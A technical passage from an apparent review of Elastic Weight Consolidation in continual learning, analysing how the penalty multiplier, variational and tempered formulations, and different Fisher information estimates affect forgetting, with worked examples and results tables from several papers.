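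Together, the separate penalties have the right precision but are wrongly centred, as if A had three times as much data as B. If a third task also has curvature 1 and its best value is 1, the running penalty gives ⅔, the same answer as training on all three tasks at once, while the separate penalties give ½.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues were right that two quadratic penalties add up to a single quadratic penalty, but its centre differs from that of the Laplace approximation's penalty. In a published reply to Huszár in 2018, they accepted that their penalty differs from the Laplace one when there are more than two tasks, but defended theirs as empirically valid.

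Tuning the multipliers can partly hide the disagreement. Huszár pointed out that larger multipliers on later tasks offset the bias towards early tasks, so experimenters who tune the multipliers may never notice the bias. In the example, a complete correction would set A's multiplier to zero and double B's, which would turn the separate penalties into the running penalty.

Ritter and colleagues compared the two forms on a sequence of 50 shuffled-digit tasks, using the best hyperparameters they found for each method. The running penalty kept higher test accuracy throughout, and its advantage was clearest with a diagonal precision, the kind EWC uses. Including interactions between weights in the same layer made a larger difference than the choice between one penalty and many. The gap remained after tuning, which supports Huszár, but this evidence comes from one small network on tasks of equal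 difficulty. The size of the bias elsewhere will depend on how much the tasks' optima differ. If the optima coincide along some direction, every version has the same centre in that direction.

Both versions remain in use. Van de Ven uses the running penalty, following Huszár. The 2022 benchmark *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* defines EWC with a separate term for each past task and a single λ multiplying the sum.

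Separate penalties can also be correct if each has the right anchor. Huszár derived the right anchor for each task by subtracting the older tasks' contributions from the running penalty. For task B above, this gives (2 × ½ − 1 × 0)/1 = 1, which is B's own best value instead of the compromise that training reached. Separate penalties help when a task's old data become available again, because the learner can drop that task's penalty, train on the data as if they were new, and fit a better parabola. But they need storage that grows with the number of tasks, whereas the running penalty needs only one mean and one precision.

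Melo, Abate and Gal (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, combine several past posteriors in another way that avoids double counting. Bayes' rule gives the posterior after task t either from the posterior after task t − 1 and task t's data, or from the posterior after task t − 2 and the data from tasks t − 1 and t. Averaging the two log-posteriors gives each old posterior a weight of ½, task t's data a weight of 1 and task t − 1's data a weight of ½. The posterior after task t − 1 supplies the other half of task t − 1's weight, so every task counts once.

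Using several past posteriors is intended to limit the damage from a bad approximation. A learner that relies only on the latest posterior inherits all of its error and passes it on. With n past posteriors, each error affects only 1/n of the regularisation. Melo and colleagues report less forgetting than with standard variational learning, but their method has to replay some old data, which the stored Gaussian was meant to avoid.

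### From variational learning to EWC

Loo, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Generalized Variational Continual Learning*, derive online EWC from a different way of fitting the Gaussian, and in doing so give λ a probabilistic meaning. Variational learning chooses the Gaussian q_T for task T by maximising

E_q [log p(D_T | θ)] − KL(q_T ‖ q_{T−1})

The first term is the log-likelihood of the new data, averaged over weights drawn from q_T. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q_T from the previous Gaussian. Unlike the Laplace approximation, variational learning adjusts the mean and the width together.

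Loo and colleagues multiply the divergence by a factor β. Setting β = 1 gives variational continual learning, which Cuong Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2018. Practitioners had already found in ordinary training that a factor below 1 often improves test performance.

For a single weight, let the old Gaussian have mean m and precision P, and the new one mean μ and precision Λ. The divergence is

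KL = ½ [ P(μ − m)² + P/Λ + log(Λ/P) − 1 ]

Only the first term depends on the new mean, and it is the familiar quadratic penalty. The other terms help to set the width. The best width satisfies

Λ = P + h̄/β

where h̄ is the curvature of the new task's loss, averaged over weights drawn from the new Gaussian. A small β therefore produces a very narrow Gaussian. With a flat prior, a curvature of 4 and β = 0.1, the stored precision is 40.

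When the next task arrives, the objective multiplies the penalty by β again, and 0.1 × 40 = 4. The two factors cancel. Over a sequence of tasks the penalty on the mean is

½ (h̄_1 + h̄_2 + … + h̄_{T−1} + βΛ_0)(μ_T − μ_{T−1})²

As β approaches zero, each Gaussian narrows to a point at its mean, so the averaged curvature h̄_t becomes the curvature at the mean, H_t. The initial prior's contribution disappears, and the method becomes online EWC with λ = 1, except that EWC uses the Fisher information instead of the Hessian. A diagonal precision gives EWC's diagonal penalty, and a block-diagonal, Kronecker-factored covariance gives Ritter and colleagues' method.

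### What β does and what λ does

If the loss is exactly a parabola, its curvature is the same everywhere and β doesn't affect h̄. On other losses, a large β widens the Gaussian, so the method averages the curvature over a broad region, while a small β keeps the average close to the mean. Loo and colleagues confirmed this on a toy problem with one parameter and 1,000 data points.

As an illustration, take two independent weights with their minima at zero. The first has the loss ½θ² + θ⁴/6, whose curvature is 1 at the minimum and grows to 1 + 2θ² further out. The second has the plain parabola ½θ². With a flat initial prior, the coefficients of the penalty on the next task are

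| Setting | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| β → 0, λ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.1, λ = 1 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| β = 1, λ = 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| β → 0, λ = 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Raising β increases the penalty for moving only the weight whose loss has higher curvature away from the minimum than at it. Raising λ increases the penalty for moving either weight. The best β depends on how far the weights will move. If the first weight moves by 2, its true loss rises by 4.67, and the penalty is 4 with β = 1 but only 2 with β near zero. If it moves by 0.5, the true loss rises by 0.135, and the penalties are 0.25 and 0.125, so the local measurement, with β near zero, is much closer.

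Loo and colleagues used values of β between 0.05 and 0.2 in most of their experiments. On two of their image benchmarks, the best value they found in a search over β was 0.2, and it did worse than online EWC. In principle the search should never do worse, because online EWC is the limit as β approaches zero. They suspect that small values of β make the objective hard to optimise, so this limit may be difficult to reach in training.

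### λ as tempering

The derivation yields λ = 1, but Loo and colleagues note that online EWC usually performs best with λ between 10 and 1,000. β cannot supply this factor because it cancels. Loo and colleagues looked for one in tempering, which means raising a distribution to a power. Raising a Gaussian to the power λ multiplies its precision by λ and leaves its mean unchanged. Earlier work on Bayesian neural networks had found that "cold" posteriors, which are raised to a power above 1, predict better than the posterior from Bayes' rule.

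The obvious first step is to temper only the old Gaussian and use KL(q_T ‖ q_{T−1}^λ). In the one-weight formula this replaces P by λP everywhere, including in the terms that set the width. At β = 1 the new precision becomes

Λ = λP + h̄

This is the carried-forward rule from the start of the section, with the same growing powers of λ on the oldest tasks. Loo and colleagues therefore temper both Gaussians. The divergence becomes

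KL(q_T^λ ‖ q_{T−1}^λ) = ½ [ λP(μ − m)² + P/Λ + log(Λ/P) − 1 ]

The multiplier λ scales both the old precision P and the new precision Λ, so it cancels in the term P/Λ and inside the logarithm. It remains only in the penalty on the mean. The stored precision still follows Λ = P + h̄/β, which does not contain λ, so the learner can apply the multiplier at every task without compounding it.

A remaining problem is that λ also strengthens the initial prior, which is part of the stored precision but contains no information about any old task. With a prior precision of 1, β = 0.1 and λ = 100, the prior adds 10 to the penalty on every weight. A weight that no old task uses then moves only 1/11 (9%) of the way to the optimum of a new task with curvature 1, compared with 1/1.1 (91%) if λ did not multiply the prior.

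Loo and colleagues found that scaling the prior hurt performance, and they scale only what the data have added:

scaled precision = λ(Λ − Λ_0) + Λ_0

This agrees with Ritter and colleagues' choice to leave the initial prior unscaled. In practice, errors during optimisation can push Λ below Λ_0 for some weights, so the program has to set negative values of Λ − Λ_0 to zero before multiplying. As β approaches zero, the result is online EWC with its usual λ, provided all the tasks have the same number of examples.

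### Summed and averaged losses

The precision from Bayes' rule grows with the number of examples. Many programs average over examples instead of summing, so the multiplier λ has to compensate for the change in scale.

Let N_old and N_new be the numbers of examples in the old and new tasks, and let F be the Fisher information averaged over the old examples. Ignoring the initial prior, Bayes' rule gives the objective

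(summed new loss) + ½ N_old F (θ − θ_old)²

If a program sums the new loss and averages the Fisher, λ = N_old restores this objective. Huszár reads EWC's multiplier this way, as a tunable number that stands in for the sample size. If the program also averages the new loss, it has divided the first term by N_new, and the penalty needs the same division. The Bayesian value is then N_old/N_new. With 60,000 old examples and 6,000 new ones, the same penalty corresponds to four different values of λ:

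| New task's loss | Old Fisher information | λ from Bayes' rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Summed | 1 | 1 |
| Summed | Averaged | N_old | 60,000 |
| Averaged | Averaged | N_old/N_new | 10 |
| Averaged | Summed | 1/N_new | 0.00017 |

All four settings define the same minimum, so a published λ of 100 is ten times stronger than Bayes' rule under the third convention and 600 times weaker under the second. Ritter and colleagues can compare their best λ with 1 because their recursion sums the curvatures. The range of 10 to 1,000 for online EWC doesn't show how far the best penalties depart from Bayes' rule unless the reader knows which convention was used.

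The effect of a given λ also depends on smaller details of the code. EWC's formula has λ/2 in front of the penalty, but *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* writes λ alone, so the same printed value makes the penalty twice as strong. Some programs sum the loss over a mini-batch of B examples, which gives about B/N_new of the full sum. With an averaged Fisher, the Bayesian value of λ is then N_old × B/N_new, and changing the batch size without adjusting λ also changes the strength of the penalty. If a program sums the Fisher over a sample of 500 of the 60,000 old examples, λ must be 120 to match λ = 1 with the full sum. Such details are hard to recover for EWC itself because, as van de Ven points out, the original paper did not describe the implementation well and came without official code.

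With several past tasks and Fishers averaged over examples, a single λ gives each task the same weight per unit of average curvature, regardless of how many examples it had. Suppose two earlier tasks had 50,000 and 500 examples and the new one has 5,000. If the losses are also averaged, Bayes' rule gives the earlier tasks multipliers of 10 and 0.1. A shared λ = 1 therefore makes the penalty ten times too weak for the large task and ten times too strong for the small one. Huszár's version of the running penalty has a separate λ_t for each task, so it can give the two tasks different multipliers.

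With averaging, the carried-forward rule can also be right. Take three tasks of 60,000, 6,000 and 600 examples, with both losses and Fishers averaged. The units change by a factor of 10 from each task to the next. Carrying that factor forward gives a penalty for the third task of 10F_2 + 100F_1, which matches the true ratios of sample sizes, 6,000/600 = 10 and 60,000/600 = 100. The powers of 10 only convert the old averages into the units of the newest task. That doesn't justify compounding a multiplier that makes the penalty stronger than Bayes' rule prescribes, so a program that works with averages has to keep the unit conversion and the multiplier separate.

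## What experiments found when the multiplier was varied

Ritter and colleagues sum curvatures over the data, so λ = 1 is the value from Bayes' rule in their experiments. A best value of 3 therefore means that the network did best with a penalty three times as strong as the one from Bayes' rule. They varied λ for both a diagonal Gaussian, which treats all weights as independent, and a Kronecker-factored Gaussian, which includes interactions between weights in the same layer.

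### Fifty shuffled-digit tasks

The longest sequence had 50 shuffled-digit tasks made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so the tasks are all equally hard for it and have little in common. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units each, smaller than in earlier work, so the tasks had to compete for limited capacity.

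The experiments varied λ from 1 to 100. At λ = 1, the network learned each new task well, but its accuracy on the first task fell as more tasks followed, and it fell faster with the diagonal version than with the Kronecker-factored one. At λ = 100, accuracy on the first task stayed high, with no forgetting in the Kronecker-factored version, but the network could no longer learn new tasks well.

The best validation error came at λ = 3. At that value, the Kronecker-factored version did about equally well on the first and latest tasks, and its average accuracy over all 50 tasks was above 90%, almost as high as that of a network trained on all the data together. The team found no value of λ that balanced performance on the first and latest tasks for the diagonal version. At each of the three values, the diagonal version did worse than the Kronecker-factored version on the first task, on the latest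 task and on average, so a badly chosen λ does not fully explain its weaker results.

The team also recomputed every old task's curvature at the latest weights, which requires the old data. This made no significant difference, so outdated curvature probably did not limit the method on these tasks.

### Why interactions between weights matter

The Kronecker-factored version relies on a regularity in the curvature of a single layer. Suppose the layer multiplies its inputs a by a weight matrix W to produce sums s = Wa, one for each unit. Take the weight from input j to unit i and the weight from input l to unit k. For one training example, the second derivative of the loss with respect to these two weights is

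a_j a_l × (second derivative of the loss with respect to s_i and s_k)

Each entry of the layer's curvature matrix is the product of one number for a pair of inputs and one number for a pair of units. These numbers form two small matrices, whose Kronecker product is the full curvature matrix. For a whole dataset, the method averages each small matrix separately and takes the Kronecker product of the averages, which is exact only if the two factors vary independently across examples.

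The first layer of the digit network has 784 × 100 = 78,400 weights, so its full curvature matrix has more than six billion entries. The two small matrices have about 625,000 in total, and the diagonal has 78,400. Both approximations ignore interactions between layers.

The diagonal version loses information about how weights interact. For example, if two weights connect the same unit to two pixels that are usually bright together, raising both weights changes the unit's input a lot, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes it. If the precision matrix has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.9 in both off-diagonal entries, the curvature is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in the direction where the weights move together and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in the direction where they move apart. The diagonal version drops the 0.9s and gives 1 for both directions.

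The two-parabola formulas show the cost. Let the new task have curvature 1 and its optimum at distance 1 in each direction:

| Stored Gaussian | Forgetting, stiff direction | Shortfall, stiff direction | Forgetting, flat direction | Shortfall, flat direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, λ = 1 | 0.113 | 0.215 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.373 |
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | 0.238 | 0.125 | 0.013 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
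| Diagonal, λ = 1.9 | 0.113 | 0.215 | 0.006 | 0.215 | 0.548 |

Raising λ to 1.9 gives the stiff direction exactly the right protection but makes the flat direction 19 times too stiff. The weights then move 34% of the way to the new optimum in the flat direction, instead of 91%.

The mismatch grows with the number of correlated weights. If the off-diagonal entries for 100 weights are all 0.9, one stiff direction has curvature 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1 and the other 99 directions are flat, with curvature 0.1. A diagonal penalty needs λ = 90 to protect the stiff direction, which constrains the flat ones about 900 times too tightly. Real layers are less extreme, but this is one reason a diagonal method can need a large λ and still learn new tasks poorly.

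### Digits in two halves, and five image datasets

Another experiment splits MNIST into the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9 and trains one ten-way classifier on the two halves in turn. The first half has no labels from 5 to 9, so training on it pushes the outputs for those labels far down. Training on the second half then has the opposite effect. An earlier paper by Sang-Woo Lee and colleagues reported just over 50% accuracy for EWC on this problem, about what a network scores if it knows only one half.

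Ritter and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 1,000,000, each about three times the last, and averaged the results over ten runs. The diagonal and Kronecker-factored Gaussians both did much better than that earlier figure, though not as well as Lee's own method. Both needed a stronger penalty than on the shuffled digits. The Kronecker-factored version was slightly more accurate and reached its best accuracy at a smaller λ.

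The learning rate cuts that kept training on the second half from diverging support the same conclusion. The learning rate was divided by roughly λ/10 with the Kronecker-factored version and λ/1,000 with the diagonal one, so at the same learning rate the diagonal penalty could take a λ about 100 times larger. The direction of highest curvature sets this limit, so the diagonal version had probably underestimated the largest curvature by a wide margin, as it does in the example of 100 correlated weights.

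The last experiment used a small convolutional network trained on five datasets of about 50,000 images each, with a separate output layer for each dataset. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each dataset at the end of the sequence. (The original table is headed "Test Error", but its figures are accuracies.) Synaptic Intelligence, another quadratic penalty, rates each weight's importance from its updates during training instead of from curvature.

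| Method | Digits | Letters | Clothing | Street numbers | Natural images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 87.27 | 79.12 | 84.61 | 77.44 | 57.61 | 77.21 |
| EWC (diagonal, one penalty per task) | 97.83 | 94.73 | 89.13 | 79.80 | 53.29 | 82.96 |
| Online Laplace, diagonal | 96.48 | 93.41 | 88.09 | 81.79 | 53.80 | 82.71 |
| Online Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 97.17 | 94.78 | 90.36 | 85.59 | 59.11 | 85.40 |

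The Kronecker-factored version's advantage over the diagonal online version was mostly on the last two datasets. It gained 0.7 points on the digits, 3.8 on the street numbers and 5.3 on the natural images. Both versions remembered the early tasks, but the diagonal one left the model less able to learn later ones, as expected from the two-weight example. As on the shuffled digits, the choice between one penalty per task and a running penalty mattered much less. With Kronecker factoring, separate penalties averaged 85.32, almost the same as the running penalty.

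### Reading the best multiplier as a test of the Gaussian

Ritter and colleagues use the best λ to check the Gaussian approximation. For the shuffled digits the best λ was 3, from which they concluded that the Gaussian was too wide. In the two-halves experiment, the Kronecker-factored version worked best with a smaller λ, which they took as further evidence that it fits the true posterior better. They also suggested that the Laplace approximation may need a lot of data to estimate the interactions between weights.

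This reading is sound if the Gaussian has the right shape but the wrong overall width. If the shape is wrong, the best λ can be misleading. In the two-weight example, the diagonal Gaussian has its smallest sum of losses, 0.500, at exactly λ = 1, so it would count as well calibrated under this test, although the correct Gaussian has a sum of 0.373.

The result also depends on where the new task pulls the weights. Let d_s and d_f be the distances to the new optimum in the stiff and flat directions, and keep the new task's curvature at 1 in both. The best multiplier for the diagonal version is then

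λ = (1.9 d_s² + 0.1 d_f²) / (d_s² + d_f²)

This is 1.9 if the new task pulls only in the stiff direction, 0.1 if it pulls only in the flat one, and 1 if it pulls equally in both. So the best λ measures how wrong the stored precision is along the path the new task takes, and it can differ between new tasks even when the Gaussian is the same.

The experiments fit this more modest interpretation. The same network with the same two approximations needed a stronger penalty on the two halves of MNIST than on the shuffled digits. For the shuffled digits, Ritter and colleagues gave 3 as the best value without distinguishing between the approximations, so the difference in quality appeared in accuracy, not in λ. They also didn't test values below 1, so their search could not have revealed that a Gaussian was too narrow.

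A best value of λ = 3 is a small departure from 1. The value was chosen by classification error, whereas λ = 1 is optimal for the sum of the losses, so even a perfect Gaussian approximation might not give the fewest errors at exactly λ = 1.

### Multipliers from 5 to 10,000

Loo and colleagues give 10 to 1,000 as the usual range of the multiplier λ for online EWC, which is much higher than 3. If we treated this range as a calibration test, the Gaussian would be between 3 and 32 times too wide, because its width is proportional to 1/√λ.

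Their own experiments used an even wider range of values. Two of the five benchmarks consist of handwritten mathematical symbols, with only 16 training examples per class. The easy version has ten similar tasks, while each task in the hard version requires the network to tell similar-looking symbols apart. The other three benchmarks are ten two-way tasks with digits and Japanese characters, six tasks with small photographs, and eight image datasets in random order. The table shows the λ they selected for online EWC and the final average accuracies in percent. "Variational" is their method, which has both β and λ.

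| Benchmark | λ for online EWC | Plain training | Online EWC | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, easy | 100 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 88.9 |
| Symbols, hard | 500 | 47.1 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| Digits and characters | 10,000 | 76.2 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Small photographs | 100 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 70.6 |
| Eight image datasets | 5 | 35.4 | 62.8 | 49.0 |

The largest λ is 2,000 times the smallest. On the easy symbols, online EWC did no better than plain training even with its selected λ, though the results varied a lot between runs.

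Differences in how the loss and the Fisher information are scaled might explain part of this range. In Loo and colleagues' derivation, λ = 1 gives equal weight to tasks with equal numbers of examples. The easy symbol tasks shrink from 320 training examples to 176, so under that convention task sizes account for a factor of at most 1.8, and the selected value of 100 is a real departure from Bayes' rule. But if a program summed the new loss and averaged the Fisher information, Bayes' rule would give a λ of a few hundred, and 100 would be too weak.

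How λ is chosen also matters. On every benchmark except the eight datasets, Loo and colleagues chose λ by the average accuracy on the first three tasks, then ran the full sequence with it. A value chosen this way may not suit a sequence of ten tasks. *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026), which applies EWC to recognising hand gestures from muscle signals, reports that values tuned on six people did not transfer to the full set of 27.

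The best λ also depends on the method and the network. On the digits and characters, the variational method with λ = 1 was about as accurate as online EWC with λ = 10,000. When Loo and colleagues added small task-specific layers that rescale and shift the network's features, the selected λ for the variational method rose from 1 to 100 on the digits and characters, and fell from 100 to 10 on both sets of symbols.

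These layers raised the variational method's accuracy on the eight datasets from 49.0% to 80.0% by avoiding a side effect of a large λ. Variational training tends to switch off units that a task doesn't need. The weights leading into such a unit return to the broad initial prior and become noisy, so training gives the unit a strongly negative bias that keeps it silent. The Gaussian for that bias is narrow, so on the next task the penalty holds the bias in place as if it stored valuable knowledge, and a larger λ holds it more firmly. The added layers let the network silence a unit for one task without fixing the shared bias.

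Only part of the variational method's advantage on the symbol tasks comes from less forgetting. With a separate network for each of the hard symbol tasks, ordinary training reached 54.1% and variational training 71.2%, so variational training also learned the individual tasks better from so few examples.

### More recent sweeps on images and in reinforcement learning

In recent experiments, the best λ usually lies between values so low that the model forgets too much and values so high that it learns too little, but the best value varies enormously. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, varied λ from 10 to 10 billion while training a large pretrained image model on sequences of tasks. They required each task's weight change to be a product of two small matrices, a common way to reduce the resources needed for training, and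 applied EWC to that change. Increasing λ favoured stability over plasticity.

A λ of 10 million worked well on all four image benchmarks, though it lowered plasticity much more on some than on others. Stability is the share of peak accuracy that the model keeps on a task, and plasticity is its accuracy on a new task relative to a model trained on that task alone. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, adding the penalty raised stability from 87.6% to 94.5% and lowered plasticity from 98.9% to 98.0%. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of objects, stability rose from 78.6% to 95.6%, but plasticity fell from 99.6% to 93.2%.

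Zheng and colleagues also ran what amounts to a direct test of the calibration reading. On CIFAR-100, they computed the Fisher information in two ways and found the best λ for each:

| Fisher information | Best λ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, from 500 random examples | 100,000 | 88.3% |
| Empirical | 10,000,000 | 87.9% |

The best multipliers for the two estimates differ by a factor of 100, while the accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point. Most of the difference in λ must therefore come from the scale of the estimates, so it is little evidence of which one ranks the weights better. According to *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, adjusting λ can compensate for a change of scale only if the change affects all examples equally. Otherwise, the examples' relative influence on the penalty changes too.

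Differences in units don't easily explain even the smaller of these values. In Zheng and colleagues' formulas, both the loss and the Fisher information are averages, and the ten CIFAR-100 tasks have ten classes each, so Bayes' rule gives a λ of about 1 for each old task. Details of the code could account for part of the remaining factor of 100,000. A model that is confident in its predictions also has very small Fisher information, which probably contributes.

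*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) also splits CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, using a modified form of EWC. Average accuracy rose as λ increased from 1,000, peaked at about 10,000 to 20,000, and declined gradually up to 50,000. Because the peak is broad, a λ that is wrong by a factor of two lowers accuracy only slightly in that setting. However, a value borrowed from Zheng and colleagues' experiments would lie far outside the tested range.

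In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the best value can be much smaller. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, trained simulated robots whose body mass drifted and agents navigating rooms with slippery floors. The changes were gradual and had no task boundaries, so the researchers recomputed the Fisher information for online EWC at regular intervals instead of after each task. They tested λ = 12, 25, 75, 125 and 175, and 25 worked best.

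In these environments, methods that protect existing weights, including EWC, outperformed methods that reset some weights to restore plasticity. Chua and colleagues concluded that stability was the main bottleneck. But the best λ was near the bottom of the range they tested, so a lack of stability does not by itself mean that the strongest penalty is best.

### How the score changes the best value

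The choice of λ also depends on what the experimenter measures. *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning* (2025) applies EWC to a model that predicts missing links in a network of facts. The final score is the mean reciprocal rank: the model ranks the possible answers, and the score averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct one. When each task contained different types of relation, the results were:

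| λ | Forgetting | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.4% | 0.229 |
| 1 | 7.5% | 0.250 |
| 10 | 6.9% | 0.242 |

Forgetting was lowest at λ = 10 and the final score was best at λ = 1, although the final scores at these two values were close. But when the tasks were random samples of the facts, forgetting increased with λ, from 2.9% at 0.1 to 5.1% at 10, possibly because later training on similar facts also refreshes the old ones and a strong penalty limits this effect.

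Accuracy can be misleading when the penalty is very strong. In the muscle-signal experiments, an excessive λ kept the weights nearly fixed, so the network still appeared accurate even though it could barely learn new tasks. The researchers detected this by checking how well it learned the last few tasks. For one type of input feature, 30 was the largest λ that left the network able to learn throughout the sequence. Networks trained with settings that avoided the problem still lost 16 to 29 percentage points of accuracy through forgetting.

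For some problems, no value of λ works well. *CLOFAI* (2025) tests continual learning on telling real images from AI-generated ones. At λ = 100,000, EWC forgot about as much as plain training. At λ = 100 million, the classifier failed to learn new tasks, and no other value worked well either. This is probably because the penalty held weights that the new tasks needed to change, and the remaining weights could not make up for them.

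## Errors that no value of the multiplier corrects

λ scales every entry of the precision matrix equally, so it leaves the ratios between the precisions of different weights unchanged. It can correct the error if every weight's precision is ten times too small, but not if one weight's precision is ten times too small and another's is correct.

How well the best λ works depends on how much the errors vary across weights. If the largest ratio of correct to stored precision is R times the smallest, then for any λ the penalty on at least one weight is wrong by a factor of √R or more. A mistake about units scales every precision equally, so R = 1 and tuning λ removes the error.

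### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

Van de Ven compared five versions of the Fisher information on the split digits and split photographs and reported each one's accuracy at its own best λ:

| Version | Squared gradients it averages | Digits | Photographs | Training time, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every label of every example, weighted by the model's probabilities | 99.12% | 84.91% | 972 s |
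| Exact, small sample | The same, for 500 random examples | 98.93% | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled labels | One label per example, drawn from the model | 99.12% | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | The observed label of each example | 99.12% | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched | The combined gradient of 128 examples with their observed labels | 99.11% | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No penalty | None | 85.41% | 69.53% | 627 s |

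The batched version probably exists because PyTorch, a popular programming library, normally returns gradients already combined over a batch. Two widely used continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, compute the Fisher information this way, so van de Ven thinks it is probably the most common version in published work.

If b gradients point in unrelated directions, averaging them before squaring largely cancels them, so the result is only about 1/b of the average square. With b = 128, λ has to be about 128 times larger to give the same penalty. Van de Ven found that the batched version needs a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. At its best λ, however, the batched version was as accurate as the empirical version on both datasets, so most of its error was in scale.

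Gradients that cancel when summed over a batch can also cause errors that λ can't correct. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rescaled batch gradient gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information if the labels come from the model's own predictions, but a biased one if they are the observed labels. In the extreme case, where the batch contains the whole dataset and training has stopped exactly at a minimum of the loss, the gradients for the observed labels add up to zero, so every weight gets an importance of zero whatever the value of λ.

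On the photographs, the exact version averaged 84.9% and the empirical version 83.3%, even though each had its own λ. This gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points over 30 runs, so if the runs are independent, the gap is only about 1.6 times its own standard error. The exact calculation on 500 examples was also both faster and more accurate than the empirical calculation on the full set. Van de Ven therefore recommends saving computing time by using fewer examples instead of a cruder formula.

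### Why confident examples drop out

The exact and empirical Fisher information weight examples differently. Suppose a two-class model with one weight assigns probability p to the correct label of an example with input x. The gradient of that label's log-probability is (1 − p)x, so the example contributes (1 − p)²x² to the empirical Fisher. It contributes p(1 − p)x² to the exact Fisher, which averages over both labels.

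Let x = 1. An example whose correct label the model gives probability 0.99 contributes (0.01)² = 0.0001 to the empirical Fisher and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 to the true one. An example whose correct label gets probability 0.7 contributes 0.09 and 0.21, respectively. The empirical value is 99 times too small for the confident example but only 2.3 times too small for the uncertain one.

Now suppose the confident example depends on one weight and the uncertain example on another. Setting λ = 99 gives the first weight the right penalty but makes the second weight's penalty 42 times too strong. Setting λ = 2.3 gives the second weight the right penalty but makes the first weight's penalty 42 times too weak. The best compromise, λ ≈ 15, leaves both penalties wrong by a factor of 6.5.

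Chaudhry and colleagues defended the empirical Fisher by arguing that a well-trained model's predictions come close to the real distribution of labels. This argument holds if the model's confidence is accurate on the examples used. Out of 100 examples predicted at 0.99, one should then have the other label. The 99 correct predictions contribute 0.0001 each and the wrong one contributes (0.99)² = 0.9801, so the average is 0.0099, exactly the true value. But programs compute the Fisher information on the training data, and a large network may have memorised all 100 labels. It then gets no example wrong, and the average falls to 0.0001.

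Even when the average is right, 99% of it comes from a single example. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Davide Wiest measured this effect by flipping 5% of the labels in the training data of a small two-class network. The flipped examples supplied 78% of the sum of the empirical Fisher's diagonal entries. A penalty built from that matrix mainly protects what the network learned about mislabelled data.

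### Reversing the logits

Xuan Liu and Xiaobin Chang, in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, propose a repair that takes one extra line of code. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. After training on a task, their method, EWC-DR, multiplies all the logits by −1, computes the loss for the observed labels from the reversed logits, and uses the squared gradients of that loss as importances. Training and prediction still use the ordinary logits.

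With two classes, reversal turns a prediction of p for the correct class into 1 − p. The size of the gradient becomes p times x, so the example contributes p²x². At x = 1, this is 0.98 for the example predicted at 0.99 and 0.49 for the one predicted at 0.7, so confident examples now count more than uncertain ones. The result is neither the Fisher information nor the curvature of the old task's loss.

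Liu and Chang measured the effect in the last layer of a network trained on CIFAR-100. Using only images from one class, they totalled the importance of the weights leading to each class. For the correct class, the total was 0.219 with EWC and 41.38 with reversed logits. With Memory Aware Synapses, a related method that rates weights by how strongly they affect the size of the network's output, the total was 25.48 for the correct class, but also 18.08 and 14.44 for two wrong classes. A very negative logit makes the output large even though its class already has a probability near zero, so this method protects weights that hardly affect the prediction.

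In one test, the 100 classes arrived in ten equal groups, and the network had to choose among all the classes seen so far. Final accuracy was 10.6% for EWC, 23.4% for Memory Aware Synapses and 29.4% for EWC-DR. With five groups, EWC reached 17.8% and EWC-DR 46.9%. EWC-DR also reduced forgetting when Liu and Chang trained a model on four tasks that combine images and text. After the last task, accuracy on the second task was 66.5% with EWC-DR and 52.1% with EWC, and the two methods learned the last task equally well.

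These gains probably overstate what is wrong with EWC's relative weights. The reversed importances are about 190 times larger for the correct class, so the two methods need very different values of λ, but the paper's sweep over λ covers only EWC-DR. The image experiments also ran in PyCIL, which squares batch gradients. Gradients for the observed labels nearly cancel in a well-fitted network, but the reversed gradients do not, because the network is far from a minimum of the reversed loss. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding this cancellation.

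Wiest tuned λ separately for each method, and whether EWC-DR beat EWC then depended on the problem. On ImageNet-R, EWC-DR scored 56.9% and EWC scored 59.8%. On an image segmentation task, where the model labels every pixel, EWC-DR scored 30.8% and EWC scored 9.5%.

### A penalty without curvature

Wiest's own method starts from a different question. Instead of asking how to approximate the posterior, it asks what training on a new task should leave unchanged. One answer is the loss on each old example. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the loss on example i changes by about g_i δ, where g_i is its gradient. Squaring these changes and averaging them over N examples gives

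(1/N) Σ_i (g_i δ)² = (average of g_i²) × δ²

With the usual log-probability loss, the average of g_i² is the empirical Fisher. So, to first order, EWC with the empirical Fisher limits the squared change in each old example's loss. The derivation uses no posterior or second derivative, and it does not require the old task to be at a minimum.

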